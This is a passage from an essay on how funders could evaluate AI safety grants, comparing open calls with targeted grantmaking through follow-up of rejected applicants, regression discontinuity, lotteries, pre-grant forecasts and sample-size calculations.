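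He was least sure about the science grants. Many had produced papers, but he found it hard to tell whether anything useful had changed as a result. He also noticed that applicants whose writing impressed him had tended to be good bets. Those applications were from 2021 to 2024, and good writing is probably a weaker sign now that AI can write most of an application.

### Why this evidence can't rank the two routes

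Six of the eight extra projects in the Future of Life Institute's call went fairly well, against 11 of the 23 that Sempere reviewed, but these success rates are hard to compare. The first judge read grantees' reports after a year, while Sempere searched the web after two, and they defined success differently. The samples are also small. Even with identical standards, the 95% intervals would run from 35% to 97% for the first group and from 27% to 69% for the second.

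Both groups also came from funders that took applications. The main targeted grant with a public argument about its results is the one to OpenAI. That grant was about 800 times the size of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in 2022 and early 2023. It was meant to influence a company's governance, whereas many of the small grants were meant to keep one person working for a few months. If small grants to individuals fail more often than large grants to organisations, the reason may have nothing to do with how the funder found the recipients.

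None of these reviews tracked the applicants who were rejected. If most rejected applicants found other money and did the work they had proposed, the accepted ones probably would have too, and the grants achieved less than they seem to have. With targeted grants there may be nobody to track, because a funder that recruits one founder has no rejected applications, only a few other people it considered, whose names it may not have recorded.

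Funders also tend to judge their own grants and choose when to publish those judgments. The Future Fund's staff, for example, preferred regranting to their open call before either had produced results. Funders aren't necessarily dishonest, and several of the judgments above are unflattering, but a funder that likes recruiting founders will tend to remember the ones who did well.

The hardest problem in judging past grants is that nobody agrees on what to measure. Papers, video views, jobs and start-up valuations have all served as evidence, but none of them is itself progress on alignment. Commenters on the video game grant disagreed about the value of *Universal Paperclips*, a popular game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which had more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One knew of nobody who had gone into alignment research because of it. Another knew several people who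 had discovered safety ideas through it and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000. A third said it had made the ideas easier to understand later. Nobody had done a survey that could settle the question. Agreement would be even harder for a theory of agency, because the reviewers who disagreed about MIRI's theorems would probably also disagree about their results.

### Studies that would tell funders more

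A funder could start by tracking the applicants it rejects. The application form can ask applicants for permission to contact them in two or three years, and the funder could then send a short email asking whether they got other funding, did the work anyway or left the field. Simply comparing funded and rejected applicants would still overstate the grants' effect, because the funded applicants were probably stronger to begin with.

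Comparing applicants just above the funding line with those just below it removes most of that bias. Economists have studied grants from NIH and from US programmes for small businesses in this way. If *s* is a proposal's score and *c* the score at the line, the simplest version fits

result = *a* + *b* × (*s* − *c*) + *τ* × *funded*,

where *funded* is 1 for winners and 0 for everyone else. The term with *b* allows for better proposals doing better anyway, and *τ* is the sudden jump at the line, which is the effect of the money.

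The method needs recorded scores and a cutoff that staff mostly follow. Many safety funders have neither, although they know roughly where their cutoff is. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes fictionalised versions of grants that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months, so the fund could have followed up the real ones. MATS could run such a study now. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, about 120 got offers, and 63 went on a waiting list. With groups of that size, a study could detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in later career outcomes, such as 80% against 60%. It should compare people who applied to the same mentors and account for anyone later admitted from the waiting list.

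A partial lottery, which creates its own comparison group, works even if the scores are no good.

Both methods estimate the effect of funding on borderline projects. They are little help in judging its effect on proposals that every reviewer rated highly, and they don't directly compare open calls with targeted grants. To compare them, a funder could list 20 neglected topics and toss a coin for each to decide whether to run an open call or search for a grantee, with the same budget per topic. Three years later, judges who didn't know which route was used for each topic would rate the results, and the funder would divide the ratings by the staff time each route had used. Twenty topics is too few for a firm answer, but the two routes would at least have been tried on similar kinds of topics.

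Funders can also write down forecasts before they make a grant. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tried this in mid-2026. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals at three donation levels, and the forecasts cost $57 in total. They addressed whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside organisation or person would do something costly and public that relied on the project's new work.

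Abram Demski requested $144,000 for a theory project, for which the forecast was 22% with no donation and 33% with the full amount. For Timaeus, which requested $589,000, the forecast rose only from 46% to 49%. The forecasts with no donation allow for funding from other sources, so the difference between each project's two forecasts is an estimate of the donation's counterfactual impact.

Nobody can check that gap for a single project, because Demski will either get the money or not. The forecasts are also rough. For a project on proving how an AI system was trained, FutureSearch put the chance of success without a donation at 11%, while an ordinary Claude agent put it at 28%. That 17-point difference is slightly bigger than the 16 points that $2.47 million was supposed to add. A 2028 deadline also suits a software tool much better than a theory that may take ten years to become useful.

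A funder would still learn a lot from making such forecasts for every grant. If it gave 200 grants an average 30% chance of success, about 60 should succeed, and random variation would usually leave the total between 47 and 73. If only 35 succeeded, the funder would know that its staff had been too optimistic.

### How few grants there are

Comparing two routes takes far more grants than checking one set of forecasts. Suppose a funder could agree on what counts as a good result. The number of grants it would need from each route is about

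*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true success rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success rate, worse route | Success rate, better route | Grants needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 90 |
| 30% | 40% | 350 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,370 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |

The last row is for a funder who cares only about rare hits. Doubling the number of hits would be a huge improvement, but the funder would need to make more than 2,000 grants to notice it.

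Coefficient Giving made just over 200 technical safety grants in 2025. If half had come from each route, they would have been enough for only the first row. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made about 100 grants a year until recently, according to Manifund. Manifund's own 331 regrants are a smaller sample than that total suggests, because Manifund counts only 201 separate projects among them. The Alignment Project made 60 grants, and an earlier UK AISI programme on protecting society from AI risks made 20, from over 300 applications.

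Theory makes up only part of any of these grant portfolios. If a tenth of Coefficient Giving's 200 grants were for pre-paradigmatic work, an even split would leave ten from open calls and ten from targeted grantmaking. The funder would then probably notice a difference in success rates only if it were something like 20% versus 75%.

Lotteries face the same shortage. An annual draw among 60 borderline proposals, with 30 winners, would need almost 12 years to reach 350 proposals in each group. The study would need more proposals if losers found money elsewhere. If a grant raises a project's chance of success from 30% to 40%, but 40% of the losers get an equivalent grant from another funder, the losers would succeed 34% of the time and the study would need about 1,000 proposals in each group.

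Rating grants on a graded scale would give more information per grant than judging each one a success or failure. If one route's projects were half a standard deviation better on average, a fairly big difference, 63 grants from each route would be enough to detect it with perfectly reliable ratings. With three judges who agree about as well as British grant reviewers do, it would take about 130 from each route.

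Funders could also pool their results. If five funders each held a yearly draw with 30 winners and 30 losers and asked the same questions afterwards, they would have 350 winners and 350 losers in less than two and a half years, though they would then have to wait for the research.
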